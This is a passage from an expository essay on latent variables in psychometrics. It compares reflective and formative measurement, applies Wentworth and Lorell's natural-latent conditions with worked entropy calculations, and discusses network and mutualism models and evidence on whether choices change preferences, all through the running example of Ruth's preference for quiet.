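Rhemtulla, van Bork and Borsboom (2015), in *Calling Models With Causal Indicators “Measurement Models” Implies More Than They Can Deliver*, accept the diagnosis but draw a different lesson. They grant that a simulation by Bainter and Bollen found no confounding when the reflective part of the model was correct. But in that case, they argue, the reflective part alone determines what the latent variable is. Effect indicators single out a latent variable because it is their one common cause. Causal indicators can't do this, because data on them alone don't determine the weights. Confounding arises when researchers have no true effect indicators and use outcome variables instead. The model then forces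 those outcomes to be independent given the latent variable, so the variable becomes whatever they share. In Ruth's case, it would be whatever connects future flats with declined parties, perhaps a shortage of money.

Rhemtulla and colleagues call causal indicators "entirely superfluous" for identifying and measuring a variable that already has proper effect indicators. I think they are right about identifying it, but causes can still help estimate one person's position on it. If Ruth hasn't eaten for twenty hours, I should raise my estimate of her hunger, even if other people's reports of appetite fixed what "hunger" refers to.

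*The Fallacy of Formative Measurement* (Edwards, 2011) argues for abandoning formative measurement. Edwards compares a formative construct to a survey question that asks for a single rating of an employee's task performance, dedication and helpfulness. Most survey designers would split the question into three. Adding up the three answers brings back the ambiguity, because nobody can tell from a high total which answers produced it. Knowing the weights doesn't fully solve this, because a component that varies more than the others will dominate the total. If nearly everyone in Ruth's town had a quiet flat, differences in the score would mostly reflect holidays and tables.

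Edwards also objects that formative models treat their indicators as free of error. But an income figure on a form may be wrong. Strictly speaking, the person's earnings cause that figure, so even this indicator is reflective. He recommends replacing formative models with models that use reflective measures. That would work for Ruth's flat, where several noise readings could be treated as effects of how quiet it is, but it doesn't settle whether or how to combine the flat with the holiday.

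Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017), in *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators*, reply to seven common criticisms, including those about confounding, freedom from error and whether the construct exists apart from its indicators. They find that critics often confuse causal indicators with the components of a composite, and treat problems common to all indicators as specific to causal ones. The distinction between causal indicators and components weakens some of Edwards's case, because the objection that a part cannot cause its whole does not apply to an indicator such as sleeplessness, which is not a part of fatigue. Theirs is a minority view, as they acknowledge in the subtitle. *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs*, written by a critic of formative measurement, lists ten works against it and names only Bollen and Diamantopoulos as an exception.

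The two sides disagree less about composites than the tone of the dispute suggests. Rhemtulla and colleagues accept a score whose weights someone fixed in advance, which is safe from interpretational confounding. They only deny that the score's components measure it. If "prefers quiet" is the plain average of three choices, Ruth's friends have calculated her preference correctly and have nothing further to measure.

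### Aggregates tailored to a criterion

Fixed weights avoid confounding, but they can be arbitrary when the components have no common unit. Births and deaths are both counts of people, so it is clear how to combine them. It is less clear how to combine income and education, or a flat and a restaurant table. In *Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates*, the philosopher Cristian Larroulet Philippi suggests that researchers choose one criterion and weight each component by how well it predicts that criterion.

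His model is adaptedness in evolutionary biology, which is how well an organism fits its environment overall. A flying lemur has skin flaps for gliding, good night vision and mottled fur that hides it. A biologist can combine such different traits by weighting each according to its relation to survival in that environment. Adaptedness is then the probability of survival given the traits. If the criterion were reproduction instead, the weights should change, because the biologist would be asking a different question. The instability that troubled Howell and colleagues becomes harmless once researchers state the criterion and stop using one name for different aggregates.

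Such an aggregate might still be incoherent. One test of coherence requires all the components to have the same effect on the outcomes of interest. Total cholesterol fails this test because its two main components, HDL and LDL, affect heart disease differently. The effect of raising the total therefore depends on which of them went up. Larroulet Philippi replies that the test is meant for variables that are supposed to be causes. A tailored aggregate only has to summarise and predict, so it doesn't need to pass.

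This is a sensible account of what many indices are good for, but it gives up a lot, because an aggregate tailored to predict which flat Ruth will live in next year can't also explain why she moves there. The proposal also needs a criterion that people have reason to care about. Larroulet Philippi doubts that socioeconomic status has one, and is more hopeful about verbal or mathematical ability, which schools could tie to graduation. Ruth's preference has at least two candidate criteria: which flat she would choose if the rents were equal, and how content she would be there after a year. If she tends to choose places that turn out to be lonely, the two criteria will give her choices different weights, and more data on her choices alone won't settle which criterion should be called "preference".

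## What does a natural latent require, and which model supplies it?

If two of Ruth's friends weight her choices by different criteria, they end up with different "preferences for quiet", and neither has made a mistake. A latent variable would be less arbitrary if observers who built their models separately were bound to arrive at the same one. To work out when this happens, Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe but explain the observations with different latent variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is.

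The philosopher Quine pointed out long ago that two theories can make exactly the same predictions and still have entirely different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell mention factor models in psychology only in passing, as one place where scientists would like a rigorous reason for choosing their concepts. But the two conditions they give for a natural latent closely resemble local independence and the interchangeability of indicators.

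### Entropy, mediation and redundancy

Both conditions can hold approximately, and the errors are measured in bits of *entropy*, which is a measure of uncertainty. Let Λ (capital lambda, not to be confused with the loading λ) be a latent variable that takes each of its values with some probability p. Its entropy is

H(Λ) = −Σ p·log₂ p

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 80 per cent of the time has 0.72 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. The *conditional entropy* H(Λ | X) is the uncertainty about Λ that remains, on average, after we learn X.

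A latent variable Λ satisfies *mediation* over the observables X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given Λ, so once we know Λ, learning X₁ doesn't help us predict X₂. The mediation error is the mutual information between X₁ and X₂ given Λ, measured in bits.

It satisfies *redundancy* if each observable is enough by itself to determine it, up to a small error ε:

H(Λ | X_i) ≤ ε for every i

A *natural latent* satisfies both. The standard example is the temperature of a gas that has settled to equilibrium in a closed container. Let X₁ and X₂ be the exact states of the molecules in two small regions some distance apart. Either region is enough for a very precise estimate of the temperature, which gives redundancy. Mediation holds too, because the chaotic motion has scrambled the details, so once we know the temperature, the state of one region gives us almost no further information about the other.

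A variable can easily satisfy one condition without the other. We can find out from either region whether the gas is warmer than 20 degrees, but that fact doesn't mediate, because the two regions still share information about the exact temperature. A complete list of the molecules in both regions mediates, but nobody could reconstruct it from one region. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* sums up the two conditions by saying that a natural latent contains all and only the information that the observables share.

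### A mediator determines every redundant variable

Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that if Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, then Λ determines any variable Λ′ that is redundant over them. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* compares Λ to a pipe between the two observables. If the same information is present at both ends and the pipe is the only connection, the information must have gone through the pipe.

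The exact case can be proved by contradiction. Suppose we know Λ but are still unsure about Λ′. Learning X₁ would settle Λ′, since X₁ determines it. Because X₂ also determines Λ′, we would learn something new about X₂ too. But mediation means that X₁ gives no further information about X₂ once we know Λ. So Λ must determine Λ′.

In the approximate case the errors add up. If the mediation error is ε_med and each of the two observables leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Λ′, then

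H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2·ε_red

If Alice's latent variable is natural, it is redundant, so the theorem guarantees that any mediator Bob uses determines it. It is therefore the smallest mediator, in the sense that every other mediator contains it. By the same theorem, it is also the largest redundant variable. If Bob's latent variable is natural too, each determines the other, and they differ only in their labels, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

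The guarantee holds in only one direction. Suppose Alice explains Ruth's choices by a single preference for quiet, and Bob explains them by sensitivity to noise, unease among strangers and love of the mountains. If Alice's variable is natural and Bob's three together mediate between the choices, Bob can compute Alice's variable from his, but Alice may not be able to compute his three from hers.

### Why the guarantee needs redundancy

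Wentworth and Lorell's second theorem shows that Alice can't get the same guarantee from something weaker. X₁ is itself a mediator between X₁ and X₂, because once we know X₁, X₂ can't tell us anything more about it. Bob is therefore free to use X₁ as his latent variable. If Alice's variable is a function of whatever Bob uses, it must be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have used X₂, so Alice's variable must also be a function of X₂, and being a function of each is what redundancy means.

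Bob's model meets every requirement that Alice was allowed to place on it, even though nobody would explain Ruth's flat and holiday by a latent variable that is just her flat. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that their conditions are the most general ones without further constraints. If Alice knew, for example, that Bob considers only simple models, or only causes that precede the choices, weaker conditions might be enough.

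She also has to assume that Bob's predictions match her own. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* considers the case where they match only approximately. Even a tiny disagreement could matter. Suppose Bob thinks there is one chance in a million that the two regions of gas contain the same random message of ten million bits. This hardly changes any of his predictions, but it adds about ten bits to the information he expects the regions to share, and the temperature does not account for those bits. The danger is much smaller with a few dozen yes-or-no choices. Fifteen such choices contain at most 15 bits, so a one-in-a-million possibility can add almost nothing.

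An exact natural latent is also rare. Redundancy requires that some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, so the observables must be strictly constrained, and mediation requires them to be otherwise independent. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* gives the example of a field of tulips and sunflowers. The tulips are red and short, the sunflowers are yellow and tall, and within each species height and colour are unrelated. The species is a natural latent because we can tell it from the height or the colour alone. This works because the field has no tall red flowers. If every height could occur with every colour, the two functions could always agree only if they were constant.

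In Ruth's town, people who like quiet sometimes take noisy tables, and sociable people sometimes rent quiet flats. Every combination of choices occurs, so the only exact natural latent is a constant. Any useful latent has to be approximate, so we need to know how large its errors are.

### Weaker forms of redundancy

Suppose that each person in the town prefers either quiet or company, with equal probability, and that each of their choices matches that preference 80 per cent of the time. The choices are independent once we know the preference. This is a reflective model with a binary latent variable.

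Wentworth and Lorell's earlier posts used weaker forms of redundancy than the 2025 paper, and the forms come apart in this model:

- *All-but-one redundancy* requires that we lose almost nothing by ignoring any one observable. Fifteen choices satisfy it comfortably. If we already know 14 of Ruth's choices, the last one reduces our uncertainty about her preference by only 0.005 bits.
- *Stochastic redundancy* requires that any one observable tells us nearly as much about the latent variable as all of them together, although all of them together may not tell us very much.
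- *Strict redundancy*, also called deterministic, requires that any one observable leaves almost no uncertainty at all. A single choice of Ruth's leaves 0.72 bits, so single choices fail this condition badly.

A comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* illustrates the difference between the stochastic and strict forms. Suppose your mirror fogs up and you get goose pimples over the same range of temperatures. Once you know whether the mirror is foggy, you learn nothing more about the temperature by looking at your skin, so the temperature satisfies stochastic redundancy. But you still don't know how warm the room is, so the temperature fails the strict condition. A coarser variable, whether the temperature is in the range where mirrors fog, satisfies it.

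Alice's guarantee depends on the strict form, because a latent variable that satisfies only the stochastic form can include pure noise. Alice could toss a coin and define her latent variable as a flower's species together with the result of the toss. The two observables would still give her equal information about it. But Bob could never work out how her coin fell, so her variable would not be a function of his. In an earlier version of the paper, from March 2025, Wentworth and Lorell promised only that one agent's latents could be "faithfully expressed" in terms of the other's. The introduction to the online version of *Natural Latents* describes the stochastic approach as the main shortcoming of a still earlier draft.

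They wanted to show that wherever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, an approximate strict one exists too, so that the difference would hardly matter. They published a proof in August 2025 but then found an invalid step that they could not repair. A note added a year later announces a new proof. The theorems about Alice and Bob don't depend on this result, because they assume the strict condition.

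### Why the observables come in two halves

We can group choices to make strict redundancy more feasible, which seems necessary because human behaviour is noisy and a single choice gives so little information. Wentworth and Lorell use the example of a die of unknown bias that someone rolls 1,000 times. One roll gives almost no information about the bias, but 500 rolls give a good estimate, so we can treat the first 500 rolls as X₁ and the other 500 as X₂. The rolls are independent given the bias, so the two halves are as well, and mediation still holds. Grouping also improves the bounds, because the error in their theorem grows with the number of observables.

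They work out one case in full. Carol has a coin that is equally likely to have any bias between 0 and 1. She tosses it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often (strictly, the median), then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. Knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from almost fair coins, whose two batches can easily disagree. The first theorem implies that the true bias determines Carol's result to within about 0.12 bits.

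Alice and Bob have to agree on how to divide the observables, and for preferences the division affects what a natural latent can include. Suppose Ruth has one liking for quiet homes and a separate one for quiet travel. If one half contains all her choices of home and the other half all her trips, a natural latent can include only what homes and trips have in common. If each half contains some homes and some trips, both likings show up in each half and belong in the natural latent. Someone looking for a *general* preference for quiet should therefore put different kinds of choice into different halves.

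### Matching the two vocabularies

Mediation is what psychometricians call full local independence, so every reflective model that assumes local independence satisfies mediation by construction.

The match between interchangeability and redundancy is looser. Interchangeable indicators only have to reflect the same attribute, whereas redundancy also requires that each indicator, or each group of indicators, is enough to determine the attribute. Two restaurant tables may be interchangeable as signs of Ruth's preference and still be poor signs of it. A closer counterpart to redundancy in psychometrics is a questionnaire whose halves, scored separately, are each reliable enough to replace the whole.

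Redundancy also explains why dropping a reflective indicator does so little damage, since the remaining indicators contain much the same information about the attribute.

### Ruth's preference as a cause and as a composite

We can see how much redundancy a reflective model supplies by returning to the model in which each choice agrees with the preference 80 per cent of the time. After one choice, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the preference it suggests, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty.

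After five choices, the uncertainty depends on how they split, because a quiet choice and a sociable one cancel out:

- A split of three to two again gives odds of 4 to 1 and leaves 0.72 bits. This happens 25.6 per cent of the time.
- A split of four to one gives odds of 64 to 1 and leaves 0.11 bits. This happens 41.6 per cent of the time.
- Five choices in the same direction give odds of 1,024 to 1 and leave 0.01 bits. This happens 32.8 per cent of the time.

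The average is 0.24 bits. The same calculation for 15 choices gives 0.02 bits. So if we divide 30 of Ruth's choices into two groups of 15, each group almost determines her preference, while mediation holds exactly. Her preference is then a good approximate natural latent over the two groups. If Bob's latent variable also mediates between the groups, then by the first theorem it leaves at most about 0.04 bits of uncertainty about Ruth's preference.

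Now suppose that "prefers quiet" is a composite. Ruth counts as preferring quiet if most of her choices are quiet, with ties settled by a coin toss. Each choice is independent and equally likely to be quiet or not. This composite is extreme but legitimate, because a formative model doesn't require its components to correlate. After seeing half of her choices, how much do we know about whether she counts as preferring quiet?

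| Choices we know | Uncertainty about a reflective preference (bits) | Uncertainty about a composite verdict when as many choices are still unknown (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| 15 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| Very many | 0 | 0.72 |

In the reflective model the uncertainty goes to zero as the groups get larger. In the composite it stays above 0.72 bits, however many components there are. The reason is that the second half has as much influence on the verdict as the first. Suppose the first half gives quiet a lead of some size. The verdict will be "quiet" unless the second half gives company a bigger lead. With many components, the chance of this depends only on how the first half's lead ranks among all the leads that a half could produce. Since any rank is as likely as any other, the probability p of a "quiet" verdict is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and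 1. The average uncertainty is therefore

∫₀¹ [−p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)] dp = 1 / (2·ln 2) ≈ 0.7213

That this is so close to the uncertainty after a single 80 per cent choice (0.7219) is a coincidence.

Suppose Alice sees 15 of Ruth's choices, Bob sees the other 15, and each infers which option Ruth prefers from the majority of the choices they saw. They will agree more than 99 per cent of the time if Ruth has a reflective preference, but only half the time, the rate expected by chance, if her preference is a composite of independent choices.

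The composite verdict fails mediation as well. The two halves are independent to begin with, but they become dependent once we know the verdict. If the verdict was "quiet" and the first half leaned towards company, we can infer that the second half leaned strongly towards quiet. With many components, the information the halves share given the verdict is 2 × 0.7213 − 1, or about 0.44 bits. In a reflective model, by contrast, conditioning on the latent variable removes a dependence that was already there.

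This example also shows why the form of redundancy matters. If the composite has 10,001 components and we know all but one, the last one changes the composite only when the other 10,000 are tied. The remaining uncertainty is 0.008 bits, so the composite would easily pass the all-but-one condition. It would still fail mediation, but someone who tested only for all-but-one redundancy might mistake a count of unrelated choices for a shared cause.

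### Independent components have nothing to share

No other formula for the composite would do better than the majority verdict. Suppose that Λ is a function of X₁ and also of X₂, and that X₁ and X₂ are independent. Then Λ is independent of itself, so we learn nothing from observing its value. That is possible only if we already knew the value, so Λ must be a constant, such as a rule that counts everybody as preferring quiet.

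The first theorem gives the approximate version. If the two halves are independent, a constant mediates between them with no error. A constant therefore determines every redundant variable up to 2ε bits, and because a constant carries no information, such a variable has at most 2ε bits of entropy. So a verdict with 1 bit of entropy must leave, on average, at least half a bit of uncertainty for someone who knows only one of the halves. The same applies to weighted sums, the highest score, and any other rule that turns independent components into a single value.

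Such composites can still be useful for prediction. But an observer who didn't already know the formula would have no reason to come up with the same one, and someone who knew half of the components would have to guess the rest. The argument assumes the components are independent, so it doesn't cover cases where they are correlated.

### Where a reflective model falls short

A reflective model assumes mediation, but it supplies redundancy only if there are enough good indicators. The three choices in the model from the beginning are far from redundant, even if one preference caused them all. With loadings of 0.8 for the flat, 0.7 for the holiday and 0.5 for the table, knowing only the flat leaves 36 per cent of the variance in the preference unexplained, knowing only the holiday leaves 51 per cent, and knowing only the table leaves 75 per cent. Knowing all three still leaves 25 per cent.

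If indicators are weak, a great many are needed. If each choice agreed with a yes-or-no preference only 60 per cent of the time, 15 choices would leave 0.66 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.02 bits if each agreed 80 per cent of the time. People make many small decisions about where to sit and whom to meet, so a preference like Ruth's may have large groups of indicators, but they choose a flat only a few times in their lives.

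When the indicators are few and weak, a constant can even be the better natural latent. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* describes the trade-off. Among the best available latent variables, those with more entropy have a smaller mediation error and larger redundancy errors. For n observables, the redundancy errors add up to

n·H(Λ) − Σ I(X_i; Λ)

where I(X_i; Λ) is the number of bits that observable i tells us about Λ. Take just two choices that each agree with the preference 80 per cent of the time. Each tells us 0.28 bits about the preference, so the redundancy errors add up to 2 − 0.56 = 1.44 bits, with no mediation error. A constant has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is only 0.10 bits, because two such choices share very little information. With two groups of 15 choices, the comparison reverses. The constant now has a mediation error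 of at least 0.96 bits, while the preference leaves 0.02 bits open to someone who knows either group.

A different problem arises when the latent variable is continuous. Psychometricians usually treat a trait as normally distributed rather than as a yes or a no. Let η be such a trait with a variance of 1, and suppose that each half contains k indicators with loading λ and normally distributed errors. Each indicator adds

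s = λ² / (1 − λ²)

to the precision of our estimate, where precision is one divided by the remaining variance. The variance that remains is 1/(1 + ks) after the first half and 1/(1 + 2ks) after both. Since the uncertainty about a normal variable falls by half a bit whenever its variance is halved, the second half adds

(1/2)·log₂((1 + 2ks) / (1 + ks)) bits

For a loading of 0.8, the second half of the indicators adds 0.46 bits of information about the trait beyond the first half when each half has five indicators, and 0.49 bits when each has 15. As we add indicators, this amount approaches half a bit rather than zero, because the second half improves the estimate by about the same proportion however good the first half is. So the exact value of a normally distributed trait doesn't satisfy even stochastic redundancy. It can't satisfy strict redundancy either, because specifying a real number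 exactly would take infinitely many bits.

We can use Carol's remedy. She asked only which side the coin favoured, not its exact bias, and we can ask only whether Ruth's preference for quiet is above or below average. With a loading of 0.8, five indicators leave 0.33 bits of uncertainty about the answer, 15 leave 0.20, and 100 leave 0.08. The uncertainty goes to zero, but far more slowly than for the yes-or-no preference, because many people are close to the average and it takes a lot of evidence to tell which side they are on. Two observers with enough data can therefore count on agreeing about Ruth if her preference is far from average, but they may disagree about her neighbour, who has only a slight liking for quiet.

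The last difficulty is that a natural latent has to contain *all* the information that the two halves share, and a preference may be only part of it. If richer people can afford both quiet flats and remote holidays, Ruth's income also connects her choices. Her preference alone then doesn't mediate between them, and the natural latent, if there is one, must reflect both her preference and her income. Alice could be sure that Bob's model contained that combined variable, but not that Bob could separate Ruth's preference from her income.

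## Can a composite be redundant after all?

The composite verdict on Ruth failed so badly because her choices were independent, but a formative model doesn't require independence. Redundancy depends on how common each combination of choices is (their joint distribution), whereas "reflective" and "formative" describe what causes what. A composite of correlated choices could therefore be redundant even if no preference causes the choices.

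### Composites of correlated choices

Suppose we score 20 of each person's choices for quietness, with a variance of 1 for each choice and a correlation of r between any two. We split them into two halves of k choices and add up each half. A half-score has a variance of k + k(k − 1)r, and the two half-scores have a covariance of k²r, so their correlation is

k²r / (k + k(k − 1)r) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

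For k = 10 and r = 0.3, the correlation between the halves is 0.81. Either half accounts for 91 per cent of the variance in the total score, compared with 50 per cent if the choices were independent. Suppose Alice uses one half to judge whether people are quieter than average, and Bob uses the other. If the scores follow a normal distribution, they will agree on about 80 per cent of people. With 100 choices in each half, the correlation rises to 0.98 and they will agree on about 93 per cent.

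A reflective model with one latent variable implies the same variances and covariances if every choice has a loading of √0.3, or about 0.55, so that the product of any two loadings is 0.3. If there really is a common cause, a composite can be about as good a natural latent as the cause itself. For example, when each choice matches a yes-or-no preference 80 per cent of the time, the majority of 30 choices differs from the preference for only about one person in 7,000.

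So a formative model also allows redundancy. But it does not explain the correlation of 0.3, which was an extra assumption.

### Why choices might correlate

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that if two kinds of event occur together more often than by chance, and neither causes the other, they have a common cause, and are independent once we take that cause into account. This *common-cause principle* implies the reflective model. If quiet flats go with quiet holidays, something must produce both, and a composite of the two is redundant because it tracks that cause.

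But the principle does not apply if the flat affects the holiday or the holiday affects the flat. Education, income and housing correlate because schooling leads to better-paid jobs, and better pay buys better housing. As Rigdon and colleagues point out, they do not correlate because socioeconomic status causes all three. They also compare thermometers with questionnaires about depression. If several thermometers reflect the temperature of a room, anyone who knows the long-run average reading of one does not need the others. But even if we knew exactly how well someone sleeps, we would still want to know whether they were planning suicide.

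In *network models*, indicators correlate because of such direct influences. In an example from *Network Psychometrics*, poor sleep leads to loss of energy, which leads to low self-esteem and then to brooding, which may make the other symptoms worse. On this view, depression is a cluster of symptoms that keep one another going, rather than a separate condition that produces them.

### Likings that strengthen one another

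The best-known model of this kind concerns intelligence. Psychologists after Spearman often explained the positive correlations among mental tests by a single general factor, g. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues propose instead that cognitive processes benefit one another as a child develops. For example, a large vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading adds new words. They show that this *mutualism* can make all the tests correlate positively without any g.

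A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose people have 20 separate likings for quiet, one for homes, one for holidays, one for meals and so on. Each liking has its own starting level K_i, and the starting levels are independent and equally variable across the population. Over the years, each liking settles at its starting level plus a small fraction b of each of the other 19:

y_i = K_i + b·(sum of the other likings)

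Solving the 20 equations together gives

y_i = (K_i + c·ΣK) / (1 + b), where c = b / (1 − 19b)

With b = 0.035, any two likings correlate at 0.30, although their starting levels are uncorrelated. All the tetrads vanish, a one-factor model reproduces the covariances exactly, and the total score is as redundant as in the earlier example. The likings share ΣK, the sum of 20 unrelated starting levels. Half of the starting levels wouldn't be enough to work out this sum, but half of the likings give a good estimate of it, because mutual influence has added a portion of the sum to each liking.

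This shows that mutualism is possible but not that it is common. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) tested it on data from 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90, reasoning that the general factor should grow stronger as abilities reinforce one another. The factor strengthened only weakly until about age ten, and a further analysis suggested that much or all of this rise came from differences in the number of subtests across age groups. The study reports important limitations, but its results don't support mutualism.

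### Three causal stories for the same data

*Three representations of the Ising model* (Kruis and Maris, 2016) proves that, for an important class of models, researchers can't tell mutual influence from a common cause even if they look at the whole distribution of choices rather than only the correlations.

Let x_i be +1 if choice i is quiet and −1 if it is sociable, and let S be the sum of n such choices. In the simplest network, every pair of choices has the same *coupling* J, which measures how strongly the two tend to agree. The probability of a pattern of choices is

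P(x) = (1/Z)·exp(J·S²/2)

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since S² is largest when all the choices agree, one-sided patterns get extra weight. Physicists use this formula for magnets and call it the Curie–Weiss model. It is a special case of the *Ising model*, in which each pair can have a different coupling.

A short calculation turns this network into a reflective model. If θ has a standard normal distribution, then for any number a

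exp(a²/2) = E[exp(aθ)]

where E stands for the average over θ. We can check this by rewriting the exponent aθ − θ²/2 in the integral as a²/2 − (θ − a)²/2. The second part belongs to a normal curve centred on a, which integrates to 1. Now set a = √J·S:

exp(J·S²/2) = E[exp(√J·θ·S)] = E[exp(√J·θ·x₁) · … · exp(√J·θ·x_n)]

On the left, the square ties all the choices together. On the right, each choice has its own factor, so the choices are independent once θ is given, with

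P(x_i = +1 | θ) = e^(√J·θ) / (e^(√J·θ) + e^(−√J·θ))

This is a Rasch model in which all the questions are equally difficult. The density of θ in this model is the normal curve multiplied by the n-th power of the denominator above, then rescaled, so θ is not normally distributed. Kruis and Maris credit the mathematician Mark Kac with using this identity to connect the two models.

Selection can produce the same distribution. Suppose people's choices are unrelated, but a magazine looks for readers with very quiet or very sociable lives and includes each person in its survey with probability proportional to exp(J·S²/2). Among the people surveyed, the choices follow the formula exactly, even though the choices neither influence one another nor have a common cause.

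Kruis and Maris conclude that these are one model with three interpretations. The three interpretations do give the same probabilities, but they imply different results if somebody changed a choice. Kistermann, Marsman and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks*, likewise treat latent variable and network models as complementary statistical tools and distinguish them from theories about what produces the data.

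The equivalence is also less of a problem for networks with uneven links. To reproduce an arbitrary Ising model, a reflective model may need almost as many latent variables as there are choices, and few people would call that an explanation by a common preference. *Network Psychometrics* points out that if one latent variable causes all the choices, no two of them become independent when we hold the other observed choices fixed, because we can't infer the latent variable exactly from those choices. Suppose quiet flats and quiet tables turn out to be unrelated among people who take the same kind of holiday. A single common cause would then explain the choices poorly, but a chain of influence from flat to holiday to table would fit.

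### How much influence is enough

Weak coupling makes choices correlate a little without making a composite redundant. To find out how much coupling is necessary, we can look at the distribution of θ. Near θ = 0, the logarithm of its density is approximately

constant − (1 − nJ)·θ²/2

The result depends on nJ, the number of choices times the coupling of each pair, which we can call the total coupling. If it is less than 1, the density has a single peak at zero and most people have no strong overall lean. If it is more than 1, zero becomes a dip between two peaks, and the population splits into mostly quiet and mostly sociable people. For a very large number of choices, we get:

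| Total coupling | Correlation between two half-scores | People about whom two observers agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 61% |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 73% |
| More than 1 | 1 | 100% |

Below the threshold, the correlation between the halves is nJ / (2 − nJ), and adding choices at the same total coupling doesn't raise it. Above the threshold, any large group of choices is enough to tell which way the person leans.

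The average choice m within a peak satisfies m = tanh(nJ·m), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. A total coupling nJ of 1.155 gives m = 0.6, so 80 per cent of a person's choices agree with their overall lean. Any 30 choices from such a network have practically the same distribution as 30 choices caused by a yes-or-no preference that each choice matches 80 per cent of the time. The lean is therefore just as good a natural latent as the preference was.

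The threshold is sharp only in large networks. If 30 choices make up the whole network, two observers who each see 15 of them agree on 89 per cent of people at a total coupling of 1.155, and on more than 99.9 per cent at a total coupling of 2.

### Attitudes as networks

Ruth's preference would be such a network if her choices, beliefs and feelings supported one another. *Toward a formalized account of attitudes* (Dalege, Borsboom and Van Harreveld, 2016) describes attitudes in general this way. In its Causal Attitude Network model, an attitude consists of beliefs, feelings and behaviours towards something, together with the influences among them. For example, believing that snakes are dangerous causes fear of snakes. People also tend to keep their reactions consistent. Ruth may believe that crowds are tiring, feel tense at parties and turn down invitations. Each would encourage the others,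 and her "attitude to company" would be the whole system rather than a hidden cause of its parts.

*A Network Perspective on Attitude Strength* (2017) tests the hypothesis that strong attitudes are highly connected networks. In the Ising model, stronger connections mean a higher total coupling, so a strong attitude should be easier to infer from a few reactions than a weak one. But a reflective model with higher loadings also predicts this, so support for the hypothesis would not be enough to show that the reactions influence one another.

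### Do choices change preferences?

Psychologists have studied one possible link in such a network since 1956, when Jack Brehm introduced the *free-choice paradigm*. Participants rate or rank a set of items, choose between two they like about equally, and then rate or rank the whole set again. Typically the chosen item moves up and the rejected one moves down. The usual explanation is that people feel cognitive dissonance, a discomfort about the good points of what they gave up, and reduce it by changing how much they like the two items.

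More than fifty years later, Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued that the same result would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose that half of all people prefer a mountain hut and half prefer a lake cabin, and that every ranking and every choice matches the person's true preference 75 per cent of the time. Of the people who rank the hut higher the first time, 62.5 per cent will do so again. But of those who rank it higher and then also choose it, 70 per cent will rank it higher again, because the choice is further evidence of their true preference. Many studies compared these two groups, because they excluded participants who chose the item they had ranked lower, about a quarter on average, but kept everyone in a control group that made no choice. In their own experiments, Chen and Risen found the usual movement between two rankings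 even when participants made both before choosing.

In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015) showed that Chen and Risen's theorem is incorrect as stated, although part of it can be saved. The example of the hut and the cabin doesn't depend on the theorem, so researchers still needed new studies to rule out this explanation. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 such studies, which had 2,191 participants in total. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49, and they found no evidence that publication bias explained it.

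Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, found no effect of choosing on later preferences in a large preregistered experiment with real money. They offered participants a lottery alongside another that was plainly better or plainly worse, for example because its top prize was 20 pence higher or lower. They randomly assigned which kind of alternative each participant saw, so chance determined whether the participant would choose or reject the first lottery. Participants later chose between the first lottery and a new one that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse. Those who had earlier chosen the first lotteries picked them an average of 6.05 times out of 8, compared with 6.02 for those who had rejected them. The main analysis covered the 586 participants who had always taken the plainly better option.

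These results don't contradict the meta-analysis. When one option is plainly better, people have nothing to regret or justify, and Alós-Ferrer and Granic say they did not study choices that involve a trade-off. Ruth's choice between a hut and a cabin does involve one, so the meta-analysis is the better guide to her case. Her choice probably did make her like the hut somewhat more.

That is still far from a network of preferences. A higher rating for the hut is evidence that a choice affects the later evaluation of the *same* option, but in a network, Ruth's preference for the hut would also have to affect her preferences for the flat and the restaurant table. This could happen through what she believes about herself. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* suggests that people often infer their preferences from their own past choices. It describes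 an experiment in which participants chose a jam and then justified a different choice after the experimenters had secretly switched the jars. If Ruth concludes from her holidays that she is a quiet person, she may look for a quiet flat as well, but then her belief about herself would be a common cause of her later choices.

### Telling a common cause from mutual influence

The original claim needs amending. A formative model does not imply redundancy. When a composite is redundant, the redundancy comes from a common cause, from mutual influence among the components, or from a sample selected in a way that creates the correlations. Researchers can avoid selection effects by surveying the whole population, but they have to intervene to distinguish a common cause from mutual influence.

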